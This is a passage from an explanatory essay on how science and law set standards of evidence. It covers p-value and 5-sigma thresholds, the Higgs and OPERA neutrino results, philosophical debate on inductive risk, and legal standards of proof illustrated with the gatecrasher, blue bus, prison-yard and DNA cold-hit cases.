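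The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. The 72 researchers accept that the right threshold depends on prior odds and the consequences of error, but they want a better default for people who won't do the calculation. Tailored thresholds are better in principle, but they let researchers who want a positive result choose how strong the evidence must be. Fixing the threshold in advance helps only if reviewers are willing to reject poorly justified thresholds.

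Some fields had already adopted much stricter thresholds.

| Use | Threshold | False alarms when there is no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Common default in psychology and medicine | 0.05 | 1 in 20 tests |
| The 2018 proposal | 0.005 | 1 in 200 |
| "Evidence" in particle physics (3 sigma) | 0.0013 | 1 in 740 |
| "Discovery" in particle physics (5 sigma) | 0.0000003 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Genome-wide significance | 0.00000005 | 1 in 20 million |

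Geneticists use such a small threshold because they do so many tests. A study that searches the whole genome for variants linked to a disease makes the equivalent of about a million independent tests, so a threshold of 0.05 would produce about 50,000 false alarms. Dividing 0.05 by a million gives the genome-wide threshold, which reduces the chance of even one false alarm in the whole study to about 5%, the same risk psychologists accept on a single test.

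Particle physicists also search in many places. They express p-values in sigmas, or standard deviations, which measure how far into the tail of a bell curve a result lies. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the 5-sigma rule to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld. At the time, physicists looked for new particles as bumps in graphs, and Rosenfeld estimated that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance alone would produce several 4-sigma bumps every year, but a 5-sigma bump only about once in 35 years. Physicists were also bad at judging bumps by eye. One program hid an experimenter's real graph among 100 simulated ones that contained no particle. The first experimenter to use it judged two of the simulated graphs significant and dismissed his own.

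The rule also reflects the harm that mistakes do. After a false discovery, theorists and experimenters may spend years on a particle that doesn't exist. But if physicists wrongly rule out a particle at some mass, someone will probably find it later with more data. According to Grosso and colleagues, this is why physicists require 5 sigma to claim a particle but only 95% confidence to exclude one.

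In practice, physicists have treated 5 sigma as a guide more than a strict limit. *Signal Significance in Particle Physics* describes how two teams at the Tevatron, an American accelerator, searched for the top quark. They decided they couldn't yet claim a discovery when their p-values were about 0.001. After collecting about twice as much data, they claimed one at p-values of one and two in a million, both slightly short of 5 sigma.

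### What CERN announced in 2012

The Higgs boson was the last undiscovered particle of the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics. Two teams, ATLAS and CMS, searched for it with separate detectors at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. On July 4, CERN (2012) announced that both had observed a new particle at about the same mass. ATLAS spokesperson Fabiola Gianotti described clear signs of it "at the level of 5 sigma".

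CERN applied different standards to two claims in the announcement. It stated flatly that there was a new particle, but said only that it was "consistent with" the Higgs. Fermilab and Brookhaven, two American national laboratories, likewise said in their joint press release, *Search for Higgs boson at Large Hadron Collider reveals new particle*, that it remained to be seen whether the particle had the properties theorists had predicted. The 5 sigma measured how hard it was to explain the data without a new particle, but couldn't show which particle it was. CERN called it a Higgs boson in March 2013, after the teams had studied its spin and other properties.

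Some reporters mistook the p-value for the probability of being wrong, and "a new particle" for "the Higgs". SciTechDaily, for example, told readers that 5 sigma implied a 99.999% chance that the particle was the Higgs. *Higgs in a box* (2022), an article about the discovery, warns that the p-value isn't the probability of the null hypothesis, but makes that mistake two paragraphs later when it describes 5 sigma as a 1 in 3.5 million chance that a signal is only a fluctuation.

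Most physicists nevertheless became almost certain that they had found the Higgs, because the Standard Model predicted it and two detectors had found a bump at the same mass.

### The neutrinos that seemed to beat light

Less than a year earlier, another experiment's result had passed the 5-sigma threshold, but the team did not claim a discovery. OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, timed neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, on the 730-kilometer trip from CERN. They seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The team estimated a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds, from the limited number of neutrinos, and a systematic uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds, from possible faults in clocks, cables and distance measurements. The combined uncertainty was √(6.9² + 7.4²), or about 10.1 nanoseconds, so the effect was 6.0 sigma.

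In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) stated without qualification that their measurement showed neutrinos arriving early, and that no error they knew of explained it. They said the result's potentially great impact was a reason to keep looking for unknown errors. They deliberately offered no theoretical interpretation and did not announce that neutrinos travel faster than light.

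Physicists had strong reasons for doubt. Nothing that carries a signal should outrun light, according to relativity, which had passed a century of tests. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had also traveled at very nearly the speed of light. If they had been as fast as OPERA's neutrinos seemed to be, they would have arrived about four years before the flash. (OPERA's neutrinos had over a thousand times as much energy, so the two results didn't strictly contradict each other.)

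In November 2011 the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos and got the same result from about 20 of them. CERN (2011) said this ruled out one source of error but that the anomaly still needed independent measurement. The following February, CERN reported two possible faults in the timing system, in a statement reprinted in Physics Today's *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012). One would have made the neutrinos look slower than they were, and the other, a badly connected optical fiber, would have made them look faster. After correcting for both, Adam and colleagues found that the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds, which is no evidence that their speed differed from light's.

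According to Wikipedia's *2011 OPERA faster-than-light neutrino anomaly*, ICARUS, a neighboring detector with a partly different timing system, measured seven neutrinos in the same beam and found that they traveled at the speed of light. In May 2012 four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, confirmed this. OPERA's repeat in November 2011 had missed the fault because it used the same faulty connection, and repeating an experiment can only reveal errors that the two attempts don't share.

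A calculation shows why so few people believed the 6 sigma result. Suppose physicists thought there was a one in a million chance that neutrinos could travel this fast, and a one in 1,000 chance that an experiment like this had a hidden fault big enough to mimic the effect. A fault would then be about 1,000 times as likely as a real effect. More sigmas wouldn't change this, because they only rule out chance. Now suppose physicists had given the Higgs even odds beforehand, and thought there was a one in 1,000 chance that faults in both detectors would produce a bump at the same mass. The Higgs would then be about 500 times as likely as the faults. These probabilities are made up, but realistic ones would also favor a fault for the neutrino result and a real particle for the Higgs result.

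### Should surprising claims need more sigmas?

In *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, Lyons (2013) argues against using a single threshold for every search. Lyons suggests 3 sigma for a way of producing top quarks that the Standard Model predicted, 5 for the Higgs, 7 for a family of speculative particles and more than 8 for neutrinos that travel faster than light. Lyons offers these figures to provoke discussion, and bases them on how surprising a claim is, how much depends on it, how many places physicists searched and how much systematic errors matter. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) also objects to a single threshold, and adds that many physicists apply 5 sigma without knowing where it came from.

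A higher sigma threshold protects well against chance but poorly against faulty equipment. With unlimited data, OPERA's statistical uncertainty would have shrunk to almost nothing, and the same bad connection would have produced an 8.2 sigma result (60.7 nanoseconds divided by the systematic uncertainty of 7.4). That would have passed even Lyons's threshold for faster-than-light neutrinos. Lyons also reports a more useful check, in which the physicist Bob Cousins asks how much larger the systematic uncertainty would have to be to reduce the result to 5 sigma. For OPERA's actual result, it would have to be 10 nanoseconds instead of 7.4. An underestimate of that size is plausible in a timing system with a dozen listed sources of error.

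A fixed sigma threshold can also mislead when there is a lot of data. Lyons imagines an experiment that should record 1 event on average if there is no new particle and 10 if there is. It records 10, a 5.2 sigma result that matches the prediction for a new particle. The physicists then run a similar experiment for ten times as long, so they expect 10 events without the particle and 100 with it. They record 31. That is 5.3 sigma, but 31 is so far below 100 that the data favor "no particle" by more than 100 million to 1. Neither hypothesis predicts 31 events, so physicists who saw this would suspect a third explanation. But the example shows that a result can reject the null hypothesis without supporting a particular alternative.

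Grosso and colleagues propose simpler thresholds, based on global rather than local significance. Local significance measures how unlikely a bump of a given size would be to appear by chance at one particular place, while global significance allows for all the places where the analysis could have found one. ATLAS's published Higgs result was 5.9 sigma locally but 5.1 globally, because a bump that size was about 100 times as likely to appear by chance somewhere in the search range as at one particular mass. Physicists have usually applied the 5-sigma rule to the local figure. Grosso and colleagues would require 5 sigma globally for new physics, and 3.5 for confirming a Standard Model prediction.

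The Higgs is an awkward case for this scheme. CMS's result was 5.0 sigma locally, but Grosso and colleagues calculate that it would have needed about 5.5 sigma locally to reach 5 globally, so on its own it would have failed the test for new physics. But the Standard Model predicted the Higgs without giving its mass, so someone could argue that 3.5 sigma was enough.

They suggest a threshold of 3 sigma for broad searches, many of which now use machine learning, that look for anything unusual rather than a particular particle. Anything flagged would then have to reach 5 sigma on fresh data before anyone claimed a discovery. They tested this kind of search in a simulation, hiding signals in 10 of 50 groups of collisions. A strict correction for the number of tests had a 4% chance of flagging at least one empty group and found 3.4 of the 10 signals on average. A looser method had a 22% chance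 of flagging at least one empty group but found 4.9 signals on average. The looser method is better for deciding what to investigate, because a false lead at that stage wastes some follow-up work but doesn't result in a claim to have found a particle that isn't there.

### Do scientists have to weigh the costs of error?

If the right standard of evidence depends on the consequences of a mistake, scientists seem to need value judgments as well as evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. His example was that people would want much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive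 risk, which is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

The threshold for stating a finding does depend on how harmful mistakes would be, and the formula t = L/(1 + L) makes the relationship exact. It is less clear that each scientist has to weigh those harms. In 1960 Isaac Levi replied that scientists can commit themselves to their profession's standards of evidence. A physicist who waits for 5 sigma needn't think about who would suffer from a mistake. But physicists settled on 5 sigma partly because they thought false discoveries were harmful, so a physicist who follows the convention is relying on the field's value judgment. That judgment is also cruder than an individual one, since the same 0.05 threshold may apply to drugs and belt buckles.

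Richard Jeffrey attacked Rudner's starting point in 1956. He thought that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. People use the same hypothesis for many purposes, and how serious a mistake is depends on the purpose. A mistake about whether a batch of polio vaccine contains live virus is worse if doctors will give it to children than if vets will give it to animals. Ben and Carla had the same problem with the pharmacy, and only the probability suited both of them.

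This is good advice when scientists can agree on a probability, but a significance test doesn't supply one. With a threshold of 0.05 and a power of 80%, 62% of significant results are true if the prior odds are 1 to 10, and 94% are true if the prior odds are even. Scientists who disagree about the prior odds could instead report how much the data should change them. Readers could then apply that change to their own prior odds, though many wouldn't know what odds to start from.

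Rudner had foreseen replies like Jeffrey's. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, and must have decided that there was enough evidence for it. Jeffrey answered that having a credence of 80% doesn't involve accepting anything about that credence. He was right about private opinions, but a scientist who publishes the figure asserts it flatly to people who will rely on it, and has to decide when to stop checking it. That decision usually matters less, however, because if the best estimate is 78%, a reader who hears "80%" will seldom choose badly, whereas a reader who hears "the vaccine is safe" might.

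Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's case in 2000 by looking at the choices scientists make before they have a probability to report. Toxicologists studying whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer had counted different numbers of tumors on the same slides of rat livers. Suppose 10 of 100 slides clearly show tumors and another 10 are borderline. Counting the borderline slides as tumors doubles the apparent risk. This could lead to needless regulation if they are harmless, but leaving them out could expose people to a poison if they are not. Douglas argues that an expert who can't settle such cases on the evidence should consider which mistake would be worse.

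With only ten slides, a follower of Jeffrey could give each borderline one a probability, or publish both counts. But a large study involves hundreds of choices about instruments, samples and statistical models, and nobody can attach a probability to every one. OPERA's 6.0 sigma depended on a list of systematic uncertainties that included 1 nanosecond for the optical fibers. The team decided it had checked the fibers enough before it had a significance to report, and that decision was a kind of acceptance.

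So Jeffrey's proposal reduces the number of value judgments that scientists make for other people but can't remove them all. Douglas holds that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not count as evidence, so scientists can't believe whatever is convenient. A toxicologist may ask for more proof before calling dioxin safe, but can't treat the harm it would do if it caused cancer as a sign that it does.

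### Public standards and private belief

A scientist can also believe something before the field is ready to state it. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, distinguished rational evidence from legal and scientific evidence. Suppose a friend who is the police commissioner tells you in confidence that a certain man runs the city's organized crime. You would be right to believe it and to avoid insulting the man. But a court shouldn't jail him on the commissioner's word, partly because that power would attract corrupt commissioners. Yudkowsky sees science as a pool of especially reliable beliefs that people can test for themselves, so it needs stricter standards than an individual does for accepting a belief.

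*Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) says that most particle physicists would have bet on the Higgs boson long before there was direct evidence for it. Their confidence was justified, but CERN was also right to wait for direct evidence before announcing a discovery. Other scientists build on an announced discovery without rechecking it, and an announcement based on what most physicists already expected would have given them no new reason to believe the Higgs existed.

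Yudkowsky's point about corrupt commissioners also applies to significance thresholds. Once careers depend on getting a p-value below 0.05, some researchers will find ways to get one, and results that pass become less reliable. A public standard has to be strict enough to work after people have learned how to satisfy it, and the 0.05 threshold often isn't. In a field with prior odds of 1 to 10, a journal may accept a surprising result with a p-value of 0.049 even though a reader who knows those odds should think it is probably false.

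## How does law decide that a claim is proved?

A court has to decide the case in front of it, while a journal can reject a weak result and wait for better data. Even if the evidence in a murder trial leaves the jury in doubt, the court still has to imprison the defendant or release them. Courts therefore use a standard of proof, a rule about how strongly the evidence must support a claim before they treat it as true.

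### The three main standards

In most civil cases, such as disputes about contracts or injuries, the person suing must prove their case by a preponderance of the evidence, also called the balance of probabilities. Courts usually take this to mean "more likely than not". For some more serious civil decisions, such as ending a parent's rights over a child, American courts require clear and convincing evidence. They require proof beyond a reasonable doubt to convict someone of a crime. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) cite the same criminal standard in England, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They consider it essentially equivalent to the rule in civil-law countries such as France, where the judge must be deeply and personally convinced of guilt (*intime conviction*).

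Two courts can reach opposite conclusions about the same event because they apply different standards of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of O. J. Simpson, who was acquitted of murder in 1995 but later lost a civil lawsuit over the killing.

The civil standard also lets a court treat as proved what most people would only call probable. In *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, Lewis Ross quotes the Scottish judge Lord Prosser, who acknowledged in 1998 that legal and ordinary language differ in this way. A civil court that thinks a claim is 60% likely will order the defendant to pay the same damages as if it were certain of the claim.

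A plaintiff can win even when their whole case is less than 50% likely to be true, because they have to prove each part of it separately. In a negligence case, they must show that they suffered harm, that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. Suppose nobody disputes the duty, and the other three parts are independent and each 70% likely. The plaintiff wins on every point, but the probability that all three are true is only 0.7³, or about 34%. This is an example of the preface paradox. If the aim is to avoid wrong verdicts, the court should consider the probability of the whole case, but legal theorists still disagree about how to fix the rule.

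### What percentages do judges have in mind?

Courts define these standards in words. Jurors in Washington, D.C., for example, must be "firmly convinced" of a defendant's guilt. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey that asked 124 American judges to express the standards as percentages, in steps of five points. Nearly all the judges were from state trial courts, and they completed the survey at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. In the table, the standard deviation measures how widely their answers varied, and the last column gives the error penalty implied by the average, calculated as L = t/(1 − t).

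| Standard | Average answer | Standard deviation | Implied error penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | 54.4% | 5.4 points | 1.2 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 73.4% | 10.6 points | 2.8 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90.1% | 7.0 points | 9.1 |

Judges who attend training conferences may not be typical, but older surveys gave similar figures for reasonable doubt. *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971) reported an average of 8.9 chances in 10 among several hundred judges, and a 1982 survey of federal judges found 90.3%. About 31% of Simon and Mahan's judges, however, said they would need 10 chances in 10. No real evidence can provide that, so they presumably meant that they would have to feel certain.

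Judges disagreed much more about the standards they apply before trial. In the 2016 report, they put probable cause, which police need to make an arrest, at 49.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 16.6 points. They put reasonable suspicion, which justifies a brief stop, at 42.1%, with a standard deviation of 22.5 points. One judge could therefore allow a search or stop that another would rule illegal.

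Jurors seem to see less difference between the civil and criminal standards than judges do. Simon and Mahan played a recorded homicide trial to 69 people on jury duty and then asked them to put a number on each standard. On average, the jurors chose 7.9 out of 10 for finding someone guilty and 7.7 for a preponderance of the evidence. Judges had put the latter at 6.1. Berg, in *Quantification of standards of proof thresholds in criminal and civil litigation*, likewise found a civil threshold of 80%, against 92–94% for criminal cases. If jurors act on such figures, plaintiffs with a 65% chance of being right will lose civil cases that they should win under the law. Results for the criminal standard vary more, and Dhami et al. cite studies in which judges or mock jurors put proof beyond a reasonable doubt well below 90%.

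Giving jurors a number seems to help them apply the standards of proof. Kagehiro (1990), in *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, reviewed experiments that compared verbal definitions of the three standards with numerical ones (51%, 71% and 91% in one experiment). Mock jurors who heard a number, with or without the legal wording, found for the person suing less often as the standard rose, as intended. Verbal definitions alone didn't have this effect.

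But jurors who are given a number for how sure they need to be must still work out how sure the evidence should make them. McKinlay (2017), in *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions*, gave 67 law students a mock civil case in which statistics made liability 70%, 51% or 50.01% likely. McKinlay concluded that they had trouble assigning liability correctly, even with a 51% standard to apply. Asking for a probability may also change the verdict. In Simon and Mahan's experiment, 51% of jurors who gave a verdict straight away said "guilty", compared with 38% of those who had to estimate the probability first. The groups had only 37 and 32 people, so the difference could be due to chance, but students showed the same pattern.

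A court can easily mistake a witness's confidence for the probability of guilt. In a 2004 case in Washington, D.C., an appeals court reversed a judge's finding that a juvenile was guilty of robbery. The finding rested on the word of the victim, who rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten, and the appeals court reversed it partly because Simon and Mahan's judges had considered 70% or 80% too low to convict. A dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". The reversal may well have been right, but witnesses who say "eight out of ten" may be right half the time or nearly always, and the court had no record of this witness's calibration.

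### Ten guilty people and one innocent

In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. This can be read to mean that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, which is an error penalty of 10. The formula t = L/(1 + L) then gives a conviction threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. In most civil cases the two mistakes are about equally bad, because wrongly taking $10,000 from one person does about as much harm as wrongly denying it to another. The error penalty is therefore about 1, which gives the civil threshold of 50%.

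The 91% threshold is close to what judges say, but the ratio behind it is hard to justify. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued that Americans are more likely to become victims of a violent reoffender than to be falsely convicted, and at one point suggested a threshold of about 65%, which would treat a false conviction as less than twice as bad as a false acquittal. Ross replies in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that critics have challenged Laudan's statistics, and that the same reasoning would justify imprisoning people on mere suspicion if crime became bad enough. The second objection is a good reason not to let the threshold follow the crime rate, but it doesn't show that 91% is right, since any threshold short of certainty accepts some false convictions in order to convict the guilty.

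The formula may require about the same threshold for murder as for petty theft. Convicting an innocent person of murder does more harm because the punishment is worse, but freeing a murderer is also worse than freeing a thief, so the ratio of the two harms may hardly change. Simon and Mahan's judges put their thresholds at 9.2 out of 10 for murder and 8.7 for petty larceny. The US Supreme Court said in 1982 that it had never approved setting the standard case by case, because both sides need to know the rule in advance.

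Blackstone's remark can also mean that courts should free ten guilty people for every innocent person they convict. In *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, DeKay (1996) explains that a 91% threshold won't produce this ratio by itself, because the ratio also depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell them from the innocent. Suppose two towns each try 1,000 people, with perfectly calibrated juries that convict whenever guilt is more than 91% likely.

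| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of guilt | 95% for 800 people, 10% for 200 | 95% for 200 people, 80% for 800 |
| Innocent people convicted | 40 | 10 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 20 | 640 |
| Guilty people freed for each innocent person convicted | 0.5 | 64 |

Neither town's ratio of false acquittals to false convictions is close to ten to one, and aiming for that ratio would be a mistake. Suppose better detective work lets Town B separate its 800 doubtful defendants into 650 who are each 96% likely to be guilty and 150 who are each about 11% likely to be. The town now convicts 36 innocent people and frees 16 guilty ones. If each false conviction counts as ten false acquittals, the total harm falls from 740 to 376, even though the ratio drops from 64 to less than 1. A court that gave the 26 extra false convictions more weight than this would need to raise its threshold for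 conviction instead of aiming for a ratio.

### When a high probability doesn't seem to be proof

The cost formula treats any evidence that makes guilt or liability probable enough as proof. Legal scholars and philosophers have tested this idea with three imaginary cases:

- **The gatecrasher:** A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. There were no tickets, and nobody remembers who paid. The organizers sue a spectator, who is 50.1% likely to have got in without paying.
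- **The blue bus:** A bus injures a pedestrian who can't tell what color it was. The Blue company runs 80% of the town's buses, and the Red company runs the rest.
- **The prison yard:** Of 100 prisoners in a yard, 99 attack and kill a guard, and one takes no part. Nobody can tell which one. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty.

All three probabilities are above the usual thresholds, yet most people who consider these cases think the defendants should win. The formula favors conviction especially clearly in the prison yard, where convicting all 100 prisoners gives a loss of 10, for one false conviction, and acquitting them all gives a loss of 99. But a court that convicted them all would know for certain that it was punishing an innocent person.

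The gatecrasher case is a weaker challenge to the formula. If the organizers sued all 1,000 spectators, the court would make 499 mistakes by always finding for the organizers and 501 by always finding for the spectators. Because the formula favors the organizers by only two errors in a thousand, even slight doubt about it could leave someone feeling that they haven't proved their case.

The blue bus example is based on a real accident. At about one in the morning on February 6, 1941, an oncoming bus forced Betty Smith's car into a parked car in Winthrop, Massachusetts. She couldn't say whose bus it was. Rapid Transit was the only company licensed to run a bus line on that street, and its timetable had a bus starting a half-hour trip along the route at 12:45. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld a verdict for the company because the bus could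 have been a private or chartered one. The judges said it wasn't enough that "mathematical chances somewhat favor" the claim. They held that a preponderance of the evidence requires "actual belief" in the claim, not just a probability above 50%.

This ruling is less useful as evidence against statistics than its fame suggests, because nobody had counted the chartered buses on the street, so the court had no probability to accept or reject. The timetable also pointed to a particular bus, and someone could have tried to find its driver. Still, the court clearly meant its rule to cover cases with better numbers, since it said that a court shouldn't find that a particular man did not die of cancer just because most men die of other things.

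These cases are puzzling because courts routinely accept weaker evidence of other kinds. If a witness had testified that the bus was blue, the pedestrian would probably have won, though few people would be more than 80% confident in a stranger's view of a speeding bus. Psychologists have found the same preference for testimony over statistics in experiments and call it the Wells effect.

### Evidence that tracks the truth

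In 2012 David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed that statistical evidence falls short because it lacks sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive to a claim if it would have been different had the claim been false. If a red bus had hit the pedestrian, 80% of the town's buses would still have been blue, but an honest witness would have said "red". Sensitivity also seems to matter for incentives. A prisoner who expects the court to convict everyone in the yard gains nothing in court by refusing to join the attack.

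In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, the philosopher Martin Smith argues that sensitivity doesn't match the verdicts people accept. A witness with a secret grudge might have blamed the Blue company whatever she saw. Her testimony isn't sensitive, but a court with no reason to suspect her can properly rely on it. Statistical evidence, however, can be sensitive. Suppose 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot and only one has paid. Joe is one of the 99 thieves, and if he hadn't stolen a television he would have gone home without one. The evidence that he carried one out and that 99 of the 100 were stolen is therefore sensitive, but convicting him on it still seems wrong.

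Smith's more serious objection is that the court can't tell whether the evidence is sensitive without first deciding whether Joe is guilty. If Joe is the one customer who paid, he would have been carrying a television anyway, so the same evidence is insensitive. Jurors can't, then, use sensitivity as a standard of proof, though lawmakers might still use it to decide which kinds of evidence to encourage.

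### Would the error need explaining?

Smith proposes a different test, which he calls normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, it would take more explanation for the claim to be false than for it to be true. If a witness says the bus was blue but it was red, there must be some explanation, such as that she lied or misremembered, or that the Red company painted a bus blue. If 80% of buses are blue and this one was red, no explanation is needed, because some buses are red. On Smith's view, a court needs normic support as well as a high enough probability. This gives the expected result in all three cases, and jurors can apply the test without already knowing the answer.

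The test is harder to apply to a real case from 1980, in which a Michigan court held the Hertz company liable for damage by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo. Part of the evidence was that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. Smith thinks this evidence passes his test, because if a truck with a Hertz logo belonged to someone else, that would need an explanation. But one such truck in ten did belong to someone else, so the explanation was probably routine. A red bus on a mostly blue route also has a routine explanation, that a Red driver was working that night. The test needs a way to distinguish these explanations. Smith also accepts that he hasn't shown why normic support should matter to the law, whereas Enoch and his colleagues do give a reason why sensitivity should.

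### Knowledge and the better story

Sarah Moss argues that people can know probabilities, and applies this idea to trials. Moss holds that jurors in a civil case must know that the defendant is probably liable, and jurors in a criminal case must know that the defendant is guilty. This explains why the statistics in the prison yard case are not enough to convict. Nobody knows from them that a particular prisoner joined the attack, just as nobody knows from the odds alone that a lottery ticket lost.

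The blue bus case is harder for Moss to explain. If a lottery player can know that a ticket probably lost, a juror should be able to know that the bus was probably blue, and the pedestrian should win. A supporter of Moss could adopt the philosopher Georgi Gardiner's view that proof must rule out every relevant way of being wrong, however improbable. The possibility that a red bus was responsible is certainly relevant, but the supporter then has to explain why the possibility that a witness is mistaken is less relevant.

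Nobody can know something false, so requiring knowledge also has the odd consequence that a jury fails to meet the standard if it convicts an innocent person on excellent but misleading evidence, even though it had no way to tell. Smith thinks an acceptable verdict is more like a justified belief than like knowledge, and that two courts with the same evidence should be able to reach the same verdict. Supporters and critics of the knowledge norm have the same disagreement about assertion.

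Under Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen's theory of relative plausibility, a court should accept whichever side's account best explains the evidence, without requiring knowledge or a threshold probability. Psychologists think jurors do something similar, building stories from the evidence and choosing the best one. The theory also explains why the evidence in the blue bus case isn't enough. The Blue company's 80% share makes the pedestrian's story more probable, but that story explains the share no better than the story that a red bus caused the accident.

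The best explanation of the evidence can still be more likely false than true. Suppose a fire had one of three causes, and the evidence makes a faulty heater 40% likely, a cigarette 35% and arson 25%. If the court holds the heater's maker liable because the heater story explains the evidence best, it will probably be wrong. The court could avoid this by comparing the heater story with all its rivals combined, but that is close to asking whether the story is more than 50% likely.

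### Defending the numbers

People who think proof is a matter of probability can simply accept the unwelcome verdicts. They point out that eyewitnesses are often wrong, so a court that prefers a witness to a better statistic will make more mistakes. Most defenders of probability, however, try to explain why the statistics in these cases fall short. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their suggestions include the following:

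- **Missing evidence:** If someone sues a bus company with nothing but its market share, the court may suspect that they didn't look for better evidence or didn't like what they found. This should lower the probability. But in the prison yard and at the rodeo, there is nothing more to find.
- **The choice of group:** A spectator belongs to the rodeo crowd, but also to the group of people who have never trespassed, which would give a different probability. This is true of all evidence, though. A witness may belong both to the group of people who give detailed descriptions and to the group who are nervous.
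- **Instability:** One witness who saw a prisoner stand aside would greatly reduce the probability of his guilt, and a verdict should be more stable than that. But the case assumes that there is no such witness.
- **Side effects:** If the largest bus company always pays for unidentified buses, its smaller rivals have less reason to drive carefully.

A practical solution to the problem of side effects is to make each company pay according to its market share. Suppose unidentified buses cause 100 accidents, each doing $10,000 of damage. If the Blue company loses every case, it pays $1,000,000, although its buses caused about $800,000 of the damage, and the Red company pays nothing. Under the market-share rule, Blue pays $800,000 and Red pays $200,000. California's Supreme Court allowed something similar in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* in 1980, when a patient couldn't show which of several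 companies had sold the drug that harmed her. The companies had all sold the same drug, which was later found to cause cancer.

Dividing the damages this way depends on the probability itself, not just on whether it exceeds a threshold. It works well when every defendant has probably done some of the harm, as with the bus companies. At the rodeo, it would charge everyone about half the ticket price, including the 499 people who had already paid.

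Ross's paper on epistemic gaps defends some civil verdicts based on bare statistics because refusing them can also be unjust. Many industrial workers developed mesothelioma, a fatal disease, after several employers had carelessly exposed them to asbestos. A common medical theory was that a single fiber could cause the disease, and no test could show which employer's fiber had done so. A worker with equal exposure from four employers could show only that each was 25% likely to be responsible. Under the ordinary rule, all four employers would win, although one of them had certainly caused the disease. British courts made exceptions for such workers, beginning with *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*.

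These cases show that a rule against statistical proof can also harm people, and that courts will sometimes relax it. With four equally likely employers, each has only a 25% chance of having caused the illness, so the courts can't have been applying the ordinary threshold of more than 50%. They changed what a worker had to prove because all the employers were at fault and the workers would otherwise have got nothing. The pedestrian hit by a bus has a similar claim to compensation, but one of the bus companies may have done nothing wrong, unlike the asbestos employers.

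### Convicting on a DNA match alone

Criminal courts face a real version of the problem when police have no suspect and find one by matching DNA from a crime scene against a database. Lawyers call such a match a cold hit. Police usually then find other evidence, but courts have convicted some people on little more than the match.

An expert may say that only one person in 100 million has this DNA profile. That figure isn't the probability that the suspect is innocent, any more than a p-value is the probability that a drug is useless. Suppose 50 million people could have left the sample, and no other evidence points to any of them. The table shows the probability that the suspect left it, ignoring laboratory errors.

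| Share of people with the profile | Other people expected to match | Probability that the suspect left the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 5 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.5 | 67% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.05 | 95% |
| 1 in 1 quintillion | 0.00000000005 | More than 99.99999% |

Even a match of one in 100 million leaves the probability of guilt well below the 91% threshold. A match of one in a billion passes the threshold, but about five of every 100 people convicted on such a match would be innocent. At one in a quintillion (a billion billion), coincidence is no longer a serious possibility.

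In 2008, a Missouri appeals court accepted a match of that strength as enough evidence, provided the amount, type and location of the DNA also ruled out casual contact. That condition matters because someone can leave DNA at a crime scene without committing the crime. The laboratory may also have contaminated the sample or mixed it up with another, which is far more likely than a coincidence of one in a quintillion. Beyond a certain point, a rarer profile adds almost nothing to the case for guilt, just as more sigmas would not have corrected the OPERA team's error, which came from a loose cable.

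The explanations conflict over these convictions. If the suspect committed the crime and left the DNA, there would have been no match had he stayed at home, so the evidence is sensitive to his guilt. Smith thinks the evidence fails his own test, because a coincidental match would be bad luck and need no explanation. He accepts that this could be a reason to doubt the test instead of the convictions. When the chance of a coincidental match is one in a quintillion, doubting the test seems more reasonable, because nearly all the remaining ways for the suspect to be innocent, such as contamination or a frame-up, would need explaining.

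DNA evidence also suggests that people resist statistical proof partly because of the particular numbers in the imaginary cases. If courts convict everyone in the prison yard, one conviction in every hundred is certain to be wrong, but if they convict on one-in-a-quintillion DNA matches, they will probably never convict anyone because of a coincidence. This makes it harder to say that no statistic could ever be proof, although a simple threshold of 91% would still convict every prisoner.

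### Could a court report a probability instead?

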